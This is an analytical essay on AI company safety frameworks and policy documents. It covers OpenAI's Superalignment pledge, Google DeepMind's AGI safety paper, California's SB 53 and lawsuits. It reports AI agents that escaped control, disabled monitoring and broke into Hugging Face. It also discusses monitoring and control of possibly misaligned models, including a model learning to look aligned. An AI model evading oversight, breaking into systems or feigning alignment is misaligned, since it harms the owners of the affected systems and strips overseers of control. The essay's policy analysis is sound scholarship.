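Five sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted for Altman's brief dismissal. Another said that it had existed from the start. Both may be true, but a shortage from the start suggests that leaders never planned to deliver the 20%, whereas one that began in November would suggest that the team lost a power struggle. The sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. If so, the team's chips depended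 on his standing with other leaders rather than on the public promise. In French's terms, OpenAI published the pledge but apparently never made it a rule of the budget process it used to allocate chips.

The sources were anonymous, and people close to a defeated team might exaggerate. But they had reason to hide their names, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company would change it.

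Leike wrote under his own name in his resignation posts that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. According to Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, he also complained that the team had too little say over the company's work. The pledge had offered the team a fifth of the chips but no say over that work, so even with the chips, the team would have had no right to stop a release.

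Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They described putting much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about how to control future ones. This could have been an honest reason to reconsider the pledge, since leaders who had come to think the team's research was premature would want to use its chips for other work. But by the sources' account the refusals had been going on for months by then, and the parts of the reply that Kahn quotes don't mention the 20%.

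### The status of Google DeepMind's paper

OpenAI made a specific promise that its leaders apparently didn't keep. Google DeepMind's best-known strategy document, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), contains far fewer promises that anyone could break. Its 145 pages cover how to stop AGI from causing harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole.

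The paper has thirty authors. The first is Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, according to the research organisation FAR.AI's page *Rohin Shah*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist, is also an author. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, are not. Their absence is weak evidence that they disagree with the paper, because chief executives rarely co-write technical papers.

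*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) claims to speak for the company, describing its contents as "Google DeepMind's approach". It also calls this approach "exploratory", a "research agenda" and "a roadmap rather than a solution". In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the blog post announcing the paper, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) presented it as a starting point for conversations with the industry. Google (2025) repeated that description on its corporate blog and called the contents "our views". In Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), Legg said the paper wasn't a matter of "you just need to do X and you will be fine".

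Axios also quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who had told the Paris summit that February that "the biggest risk could be missing out". His remark and the paper can both be sincere. But Google owns Google DeepMind, so Pichai's remark is probably a better guide than the paper to whether it would delay an important product.

The two main parts of the paper also differ in how much authority they have. According to the paper, the company carries out its misuse strategy through the Frontier Safety Framework, which is company policy. For misalignment, the paper proposes two lines of defence. The first is to train the model to pursue the right goals, using AI systems to help people judge its answers. The second, in case the training fails, is to limit the model's access and monitor what it does, as a company would with an untrusted employee.

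The Frontier Safety Framework also had a section on misalignment, and the outside groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research advised on it. But in a passage from version 3.0 that Stelling and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind called its misalignment thresholds "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no criteria for how much of this risk it would accept. An executive could therefore have released a model above one of these thresholds without exceeding any stated limit on this risk.

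Neither blog post mentions an executive decision that depends on the paper. The closest link to the company's decisions is Legg, who leads its AGI Safety Council. That council advises on safety measures. It works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by Ibrahim, which reviews projects and advises the teams working on them. Legg can bring the paper's ideas into these discussions, but Dragan and colleagues describe both councils as advisory and don't mention a power to stop a project.

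A decision that followed the paper's reasoning would be better evidence that the company had adopted it. The paper describes four arguments that a model is safe enough despite possible misalignment: the model is unable to cause severe harm, supervision would catch harmful actions in time, training gave the model no reason to misbehave, or researchers understand its internal workings well enough to rule out harm. Google DeepMind would be following the paper if it held back a Gemini model until its staff had completed one of these arguments.

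Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, praised Google for writing its plan down, which he considers much better than keeping a plan private. The praise is fair, but calling it Google's plan assumes that the company's leaders have adopted it. Shah may not have wanted the paper to bind them. In a podcast interview, Rob Wiblin described him as unenthusiastic about companies making firm safety commitments under public or political pressure. Anyone accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise in this paper would therefore have to show that the paper made that promise.

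### Who decides and who can veto

Safety frameworks are supposed to be more definite about authority. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 20% for governance. Anthropic scored highest with 49%, followed by G42 (38%) and OpenAI (35%). Google DeepMind scored 12%, partly because its framework no longer names its councils, although its *Responsibility & Safety* web page still describes two of them.

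Anthropic and OpenAI scored well for different things. These scores are for the versions in force in 2025:

| What the framework provides | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model | 75% | 75% |
| An executive responsible for risk | 75% | 0% |
| A standing committee to advise management | 10% | 90% |
| Someone to challenge management's decisions | 25% | 50% |
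| A board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% |
| An oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% |

OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group or decide without it. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, oversees the leaders and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different one. So the staff who know most about a model can only advise, and the directors who can overrule management depend on others to tell them what is happening.

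Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination". The officer's duties included approving training and release decisions and ensuring that the policy had enough resources. Nobody had a similar formal duty to argue for the Superalignment team's computing power. But Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's officer was meant to make decisions or challenge the people making them. If the officer shares responsibility for getting models released, they may be a poor check on those releases.

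Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust received the reports behind these decisions. Anthropic also consulted the Trust on changes to the policy, but that consultation did not give the Trust a veto. Since February 2026, however, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for some risk reports.

A company can score well on governance by describing many advisers in detail, even if no one can stop the chief executive. Naver scored only 18% overall, but its board or the board's risk committee makes the final decision, which gives its directors more formal control than Anthropic's directors had in 2025.

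The voting rule can matter more than who is on a committee. Under the training guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, any one of several senior leaders can veto a run. Suppose there are five leaders, each with a 20% chance of objecting to a dangerous run. If they judged independently, the chance of at least one veto would be about 67%, while the chance of a majority objecting would be only about 6%. But if each leader also had a 5% chance of objecting to a safe run, single vetoes would block about 23% of safe runs, which helps to explain why companies rarely give this power to many people. Leaders who face the same commercial pressure don't judge independently, so the veto's real benefit is probably smaller.

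### When a board overruled management

The best-known case of a board overruling an AI company's management is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. The directors had the formal power to dismiss him, but most of the staff sided with Altman, and he was soon back in charge. Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted taking part, and he and several other directors left the board. The directors weren't enforcing a safety framework, because OpenAI hadn't published its first one yet. The episode still shows the risk of relying on formal powers, since staff could also refuse to accept a board's decision to block a popular release.

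A quieter veto might never become public. OpenAI committed in its framework to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, but that wouldn't cover a release that the board had blocked. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 would count as a veto only if leaders had wanted to release the model and one of these bodies had stopped them. A lack of known vetoes is therefore weak evidence that the bodies never use their power. They may also have influence without using that power, if managers drop proposals that they expect the board to reject.

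### Influence without authority

Defenders of these documents can reply that a published text helps safety staff even if it doesn't bind anyone, because they can cite it when they argue for more time or money. Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic built its jailbreak protections supports this, although in that case the company's leadership backed the policy.

Google DeepMind's paper might help staff in another way. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on safeguards that engineers could quickly add to the company's current methods. If staff have already built and tested a monitoring system, a worried executive can turn it on in weeks. The paper doesn't oblige her to, but the research makes it easier for her to agree. Shah has called company safety teams "probably the biggest force for what actually happens on a technical level", and much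 of their work doesn't need a formal commitment.

The Superalignment pledge is the obvious counterexample. It was public, it included a number, and a board member was there to argue for it, yet leaders kept refusing the team's requests. One reason may be that outsiders couldn't see the refusals. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how many chips the team had, and employees who left risked their equity if they complained. If OpenAI had published the team's share of chips every quarter, a journalist could have asked about the shortfall while the team still existed. The number later let Kahn compare what the team received with what OpenAI had promised, but by then the comparison could only embarrass the company.

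Staff have more leverage when they can safely tell someone that the company is ignoring its own safety document. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42 90% for encouraging staff to speak up. OpenAI got 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but didn't promise in its framework to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Leike apparently still thought that employees could change OpenAI without formal power. He ended his resignation posts by telling them he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

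Executives can also quote these documents against the safety teams that wrote them. Shah and colleagues write that if a reckless developer races ahead, restraint by the others "may not accomplish very much". They meant this as a reason for industry-wide standards, but a manager could cite it as a reason to release a model on schedule.

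## What changes when the law enforces the text

Since 1 January 2026, an AI company that departs from its own safety framework can break California law. Before then, an executive who overrode a safety team risked little more than resignations and bad press. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, places its strictest duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

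### What SB 53 requires

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, the security of model weights, and the danger that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines catastrophic risk to cover a model contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

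A company with a weak plan can still satisfy a duty to describe its approach. The legislature set no thresholds of its own and didn't specify how well safeguards must work.

California's law makes quiet edits harder. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Google DeepMind made unexplained edits in September 2025, a week before California enacted the law. Material edits like those would now need a public reason. But a company could still loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. By the release, it only has to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

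The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. This rule can apply to statements made outside the framework, such as in a blog post or an interview. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The exemption doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misread its framework might not be liable for saying it complied but still be liable for failing to comply.

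*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and allows only the state's attorney general to sue for it.

The European Union relies more on regulators and less on public readers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company can sign the EU's code of practice to show that it complies. Signatories give regulators their full frameworks, while the public may get only a summary. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

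New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 but allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no company has had to comply with its main duties. Illinois has an audit law that addresses a gap in SB 53. The California law makes a company describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, but doesn't require an outsider to check that the company followed its framework.

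### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released it without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework requires at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

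OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only when a model has High hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed this model lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

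The framework's warning about such models mentioned both abilities, which gives OpenAI's reading some support. But OpenAI published the clarification with the model instead of amending the framework first. A company invites suspicion when it explains a rule only once it needs the narrower reading, even if it always meant that reading.

The factual half of the reply is weaker. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, backed by the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI was also more cautious about a similar uncertainty in cybersecurity. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it applied the High cybersecurity level although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached it. The same caution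 about autonomy would have led OpenAI to apply the misalignment safeguards too.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, no official finding on the allegation appears to be public. The Midas Project can't force one, because it has no right to sue for the penalty.

Calvin made a similar argument in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He told Fortune (2026) that it looked "awfully like" one of the models involved had met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If he was right, OpenAI was required to apply the safeguards to that model that it later applied to Astra.

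### Factual claims and puffery

Consumer-protection and securities law covered misleading statements long before SB 53. Both distinguish factual claims from puffery, which is praise so vague or subjective that no reasonable customer or investor would rely on it, such as "the best coffee in town." "We roast our beans every morning" is a factual claim because someone can check whether it is true.

Courts generally don't treat a broken promise as a false statement unless the company didn't intend to keep it when it made it, in which case the promise can be fraud. This is the closest the law comes to testing whether a company means what it writes, and proving this kind of fraud usually takes internal evidence.

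Courts have been lenient about general statements of principle. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected Hewlett-Packard shareholders' claim that the company's ethics code had misled them, although the chief executive who promoted the code had violated it. The court considered such codes aspirational. A company could defend a safety framework the same way, though the defence would work better for a passage about values than for a rule about testing.

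Anthropic's founders call the company "a deeply values-driven organisation" in its share prospectus, as quoted in People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. This is almost certainly puffery, because there is no measure of how values-driven a company is, and a shareholder who lost money couldn't show when the statement became false.

The other sentence comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI wrote that it was treating the launch as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". This is a factual claim, and if "associated" includes the misalignment safeguards, it was probably false. OpenAI would answer that it had explained its narrower reading in the same document, so readers weren't misled, and that it had made the statement in good faith. That is a decent defence against a charge of lying, but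 it wouldn't settle whether OpenAI complied with its framework.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. His two claims are public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim directly seeks penalties under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws.

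The choice of law affects the possible penalties. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026: *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). A penalty table from the California Attorney General lists that amount as the maximum, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But the older law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a court can order the company to change how it works. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices (Associated Press, 2026: *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

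In part of the case, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. "Constant oversight" is specific enough to be a factual claim. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers deemed important. If the assurances came before that admission, and the people who gave them knew about the monitoring gap, California would have most of what it needs to support a charge of safety-washing.

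So far these are only allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta says the company withheld information. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly.

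Other states have also used general consumer law against OpenAI's safety claims. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings. That case is about harm to users, including children, and has little to do with safety frameworks, but it raises much the same legal question of whether the company's public assurances were deceptive.

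### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. OpenAI ruled out going public that year, citing safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, so it has no equivalent document.

Securities law is stricter about a prospectus than about most corporate writing. Investors can generally hold the company liable for a material false statement in one without proving that anybody meant to deceive them. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risk factors, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250. Anthropic warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after release.

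Anthropic describes a procedure in its Responsible Scaling Policy and explains in its prospectus how that procedure might fail, so the two documents don't contradict each other. This might still alarm a reader of the policy, because thresholds and risk reports are useful only if the company can find out what its models can do.

The warnings are also weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. A company can be sued for leaving out a risk, while adding one has almost no downside. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The filing is written for investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else.

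A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a possibility. Anthropic warned investors that its models could gain access to third-party systems. It has also said that its systems have hacked into places they shouldn't have, so investors need to know about those incidents to understand the warning.

The business plan is more revealing than the risk factors. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A model that can automate AI research also triggers the commitment to delay in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). So Anthropic is telling investors that it must hurry to build a model that might require it to delay under its own policy.

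Both can be true, since that duty lasts only while Anthropic has a significant lead. But Mowshowitz also thinks that in the prospectus Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If Anthropic would hold back a valuable model, that matters to investors, because a delay could hurt the share price. If it wouldn't, people who relied on the policy have the wrong impression. A difference in emphasis is hard to turn into a legal claim, but comparing the two documents can help readers judge how firm the delay commitment is.

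### The White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to a September Associated Press report. KPBS describes the agreement as nonbinding, so a company that signed it and never hires an auditor breaks its commitment but owes no penalty under the accord.

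Consumer law applies to a company's factual claims about the accord, whether or not the accord's promises are binding. For example, a company makes a false claim if it tells customers that an auditor has approved its controls when there is no auditor. SB 53 may also apply if the claim is about managing catastrophic risk. A company that signs the accord therefore takes less legal risk if it doesn't advertise its compliance. OpenAI has described its agreements with outside evaluators as fulfilling the accord. That description is more informative than its signature because the company can get into legal trouble if the description is misleading.

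### Whether liability makes texts truthful or vague

Supporters of liability argue that companies will stop making promises they don't expect to keep once breaking them is illegal. Opponents answer that company lawyers will replace each "will" with "may", leaving nothing to enforce. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives opponents a good example, because OpenAI defended itself partly by admitting that its wording was ambiguous.

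Companies have revised or reinterpreted several rules since SB 53 took effect:

| Change in 2026 | Wording | Demand on the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI limits a misalignment rule to models with long-range autonomy (February) | More precise | Lighter |
| Anthropic replaces its general pledge to pause (February) | Vaguer | Lighter |
| Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months (February) | More precise | Heavier |
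| Anthropic adds a second test to its threshold for automated AI research (by July) | More precise | Heavier |
| Anthropic gives fewer staff its unredacted risk reports (July) | About as precise | Lighter |

Only one of the five changes made the text vaguer, but three made it less demanding. This fits a third possibility, that liability makes companies promise less and state it clearly. Such a text would be more truthful, because companies' conduct would match it more often, but it would protect people less. Five changes from two companies are far too few to establish a pattern, and the law may not have caused any of them. Anthropic's rewrite was under way months before California enacted SB 53.

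The fines are probably too small to have much effect on wording. With a maximum of $1 million per violation, a company with a 10% chance of missing a specific promise faces an expected penalty of at most $100,000. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, enough to pay the maximum 131,000 times. A court order or damage to its reputation would worry it much more.

Companies can also respond by moving rules out of their frameworks, because SB 53 obliges a developer to comply with its framework but not with its other publications. For example, OpenAI announced monitoring rules in an August 2026 blog post. If it dropped them, it would have to publish a justification only if they had become part of its framework. OpenAI hasn't cited the law as its reason for announcing them in a blog post.

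The California suit gives lawyers a stronger reason for caution than the fines do, because it uses OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence that the company knew about the danger. A company that had published less would have given Bonta less to quote. He cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, and its report that agents inside the company were able to disable monitoring.

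Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the full extent of the incidents, so saying nothing would have been risky too. A lawyer who studied the complaint might advise the company to keep reporting its failures and stop claiming constant oversight, and readers would lose very little if companies took that advice.

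## Insincerity and inadequacy as separate criticisms

A company is insincere if it doesn't intend to do what it wrote, and its plan is inadequate if carrying it out would still leave too much risk. A court is much better able to decide whether OpenAI kept its agents under constant oversight than whether constant oversight would have been enough. Critics often make the two complaints together, and some treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

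### The four combinations

| | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | INPO, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, greatly reduced the risk of accidents | OpenAI tested a model built for long tasks, but the tests missed failures that appeared once staff used it |
| Insincere | Invented: a company publishes a rule that keeps training runs off the internet, then exempts every run | Invented: a company promises a filter that it knows users can evade with a spelling mistake, and plans to turn it off after the launch |

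OpenAI appears to have been sincere in this case, because it ran the tests and, when they proved insufficient, paused access and built new ones. The hypothetical company that exempts every training run has a good rule, so an outsider who could enforce it would solve the problem.

Whether a plan is adequate depends on the danger. An AI company's safeguards might stop a novice from making a biological weapon but do nothing about a model that is smarter than its developers.

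### Evidence that supports only one criticism

OpenAI's leaders reportedly refused to give the Superalignment team the chips they had promised it. The refusal is evidence about whether they meant the promise, but not about whether the research would have succeeded with the promised fifth of the company's computing power. In comments for MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Matthew Gray called the team's four-year goal "wildly unrealistic", though he greatly appreciated that OpenAI had acknowledged the problem and made a prediction that could turn out wrong. His doubts about the goal would have applied even if the team had received all the chips it was promised.

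A weak plan can be slight evidence of sincerity. When Google DeepMind published its first framework in 2024, a critic wrote that it deserved little credit because it contained no commitments. In the discussion under *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, an employee replied that the science was at an early stage and that they were glad the company's leaders took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which ones to make. Leaders who expect to keep their promises have a reason to make fewer. An insincere company might also avoid promises, but Google DeepMind was already publishing results of dangerous-capability tests that its framework didn't require it to run, which is some further evidence of sincerity.

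Some evidence supports both criticisms. If an engineer tells executives that a safeguard doesn't work, and they keep advertising it, the engineer's message is evidence that the safeguard is inadequate and that the advertising is insincere.

### Three reviews that find the plans inadequate

Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the UK government asked seven companies to publish their safety policies, hoping to encourage transparency. Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed six of them and said he would give every company an F, though some would get "a much higher F grade than others". He thought any technical work that brought smarter-than-human AI closer carried an unacceptable risk. The most careful companies planned to keep scaling until some vague condition was met. Soares instead wanted companies not to scale further unless they could point to a strong need to do so.

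Cambridge reviewers gave Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75% for the same documents, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*. The two sets of grades are compatible because the Cambridge reviewers only checked whether the companies had provided what the government asked for. A company could provide all of it and still have no safe way to build a superintelligence. Mowshowitz makes a related point in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, that a company can do better than its competitors and still fall short of what safety requires.

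In an earlier draft, Soares ranked Google DeepMind below Microsoft, partly because its answers seemed to contain more "smoke and mirrors" about short-term problems such as bias. Gray, who had read the policies more closely, pointed out that Google DeepMind mentioned bias in the same sentence as helping somebody assemble a bioweapon, so it probably wasn't changing the subject. He did think it had changed the subject elsewhere, by answering a question about monitoring risks with a discussion of benefits to science. Soares moved Google DeepMind above Microsoft but still gave it an F, so the failing grade didn't depend on his suspicion about its motives.

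The best reply to Soares is that a developer can hardly pass his test without stopping. He saw only "some faint hope" that alignment would prove tractable in the coming decades. A much more hopeful reader could give several of the same six documents a decent grade. His grades therefore mostly reflect how hard he thinks the problem is, though this doesn't show that he is wrong.

A later review, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, depends less on that belief. It examines five frameworks, all since replaced, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. MIRI published the review, but the views are the writers' own. They compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield. The frameworks are meant to avoid dangers that a company can detect, and some support research into better detection, but they barely address dangers that nobody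 can detect yet.

Anthropic promised a "compelling case" that it wasn't overlooking any threat that posed a substantial risk. It also left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the danger wasn't well enough understood. Collman and colleagues object that failing to understand a danger is no reason to think it is small. They also insert words they think the companies left out, such as "we believe" in Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for all its current models.

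They want companies to estimate the total risk, including the chance that tests miss a dangerous capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time, and the company then applies safeguards that prevent a disaster 90% of the time. If the tests miss it, the company applies no safeguards and a disaster follows. The total risk is 2.8%, made up of 2% from missed capabilities and 0.8% from failed safeguards. A framework that discussed only how well the safeguards work would cover less than a third of that risk, and dangers that nobody has thought of would add to the total.

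Nobody knows the inputs, however. If the tests catch only 40% of dangerous models, the total rises to 6.4%. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agree that a limit on risk is more principled than a capability threshold, but they warn that risk is harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies choose a risk limit, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

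That is a good argument against letting a shaky estimate decide whether to release a model, but not against publishing the estimate. Collman and colleagues point out that even a rough guess is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for a different response from a 0.2% chance. Koessler and colleagues also want companies to state a risk limit, and none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored fully did so.

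Zvi Mowshowitz was much friendlier to Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, but almost as pessimistic about whether it would work. The paper relies heavily on amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge answers they couldn't judge alone. In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Mowshowitz calls this a way of detecting misaligned behaviour, which Google DeepMind would then train the model to stop. He worries that the model would learn to look aligned. He also doubts that people could understand a very capable model's real reasons even if another AI reported them accurately.

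He proposes a test that researchers could run now. They could ask people who have never learned to code to judge programming work with an AI's help, and measure how often they are right. If the non-coders do badly, experts will probably do badly at judging models far ahead of them.

In the discussion under Google DeepMind's summary of the paper, one of its authors answered a similar criticism by saying that the method doesn't assume the competing models want to tell the truth, but aims to set up a game in which honesty wins. Theorems establish something close to this under certain assumptions, though the author conceded that models trained in practice may not find the winning strategy. This answer is better than a general expression of confidence because it identifies a possible failure that researchers can study.

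Mowshowitz was most alarmed by the paper's assumption that AI won't improve in large, sudden jumps. He thought the releases of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already been rather sudden. An author replied that the paper's approach should cope with bigger jumps than those, and that a new model can look like a jump to users when its developers saw steady progress, but added that "of course we could be wrong".

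Part of the disagreement is about scope. The paper covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence for later work. Mowshowitz praises it for stating its assumptions and exclusions openly, but thinks somebody at Google should already be working on the longer-term problems.

### From inadequacy to insincerity

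Some critics argue that a plan this weak can't be honest. The argument needs four premises:

1. The plan would fail.
2. Its authors know this.
3. They could do better.
4. They present the plan as enough.

Together these four claims would support a serious charge, but a review like Soares's is mostly evidence for the first, that the plan would fail. Suppose a critic is 90% sure of that. If the plan would fail, she thinks there is a 30% chance that its authors know. If they know, she thinks there is a 50% chance that they could do better, and if they could, a 40% chance that they present the plan as enough. The probability that all four claims are true is then 5.4%. If she became certain that the plan would fail, it would rise only to 6%.

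A critic who thinks a plan would fail can't easily conclude that its writers know this, because people who have studied alignment for years disagree about how difficult it is. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) lists even the claim that "AI safety will not be solved on its own" among those that are not widely agreed upon. Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's paper, once commented that another plan, which he broadly liked, seemed to have an "unwarranted amount of doom mentality". He wasn't defending his employer's paper, so the comment is decent evidence that he really is more optimistic than MIRI. Someone with his views could write and believe in a plan that Soares would judge inadequate.

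Whether a company could do better depends partly on its competitors. Any company could follow Soares's advice and stop, but its leaders may share Anthropic's worry about leaving the lead to less careful rivals. That worry gives them a convenient reason to continue, though it might still be justified.

Competition is a worse excuse for keeping quiet about risk than for lacking a safeguard. Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest estimate would discourage investors and make policymakers question whether to allow these companies. If so, a company has a commercial reason not to publish one. But if its leaders have a frightening estimate and hide it because readers would act on it, they are misleading those readers. A company that doesn't adopt a safeguard because of competition can still say that it thinks the safeguard is necessary, much as Anthropic does in its recommendations for the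 whole industry.

Companies' admissions often contradict the last premise. In its contribution to the 2023 summit, OpenAI wrote that current alignment techniques "will not work for superintelligence", which Gray thought was surprisingly good. xAI's draft framework described its plans for loss of control as "not yet fully developed". *I read every major AI lab's safety plan*, a summary of the frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, notes that each company acknowledges its work is highly, perhaps existentially, dangerous.

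Such admissions sometimes make headlines. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, included the paper's warning about threats that could "permanently destroy humanity". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, writing in Import AI (2025), praised Google DeepMind for its honesty about misalignment and was puzzled that people weren't paying more attention. He mentioned that some readers consider such warnings "galaxy brained marketing", presumably because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. Marketing might explain a vague warning about the power of AI, but it doesn't explain xAI's admission well, because unfinished safety plans don't make a product sound impressive.

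Admitting a danger to one audience doesn't show that a company is candid about other dangers or with other audiences. If xAI had told legislators in the same month it released its draft framework that it had adequately addressed the risk of loss of control, the draft would have strengthened the charge of insincerity by showing that the company knew otherwise.

### Motivated reasoning

Collman and colleagues don't accuse anybody of lying. They say they can only guess at the mixture of "honest mistakes, habitual practices, motivated reasoning, cynical craft, or other causes" behind the gaps. But they insist it is no coincidence that the gaps suit the companies. Motivated reasoning falls between honest mistakes and cynical craft, since somebody reaches a conclusion because it is convenient but believes the evidence led there.

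One reader of Mowshowitz's review was sure that the people who write such documents do so in good faith, but noticed that the documents never recommend anything drastically at odds with racing ahead. The reader called the assumption of steady progress "rather convenient". Another reader replied that it was convenient but still reasonable. Both can be right, because convenience is a reason to check an assumption more carefully, not evidence that it is false.

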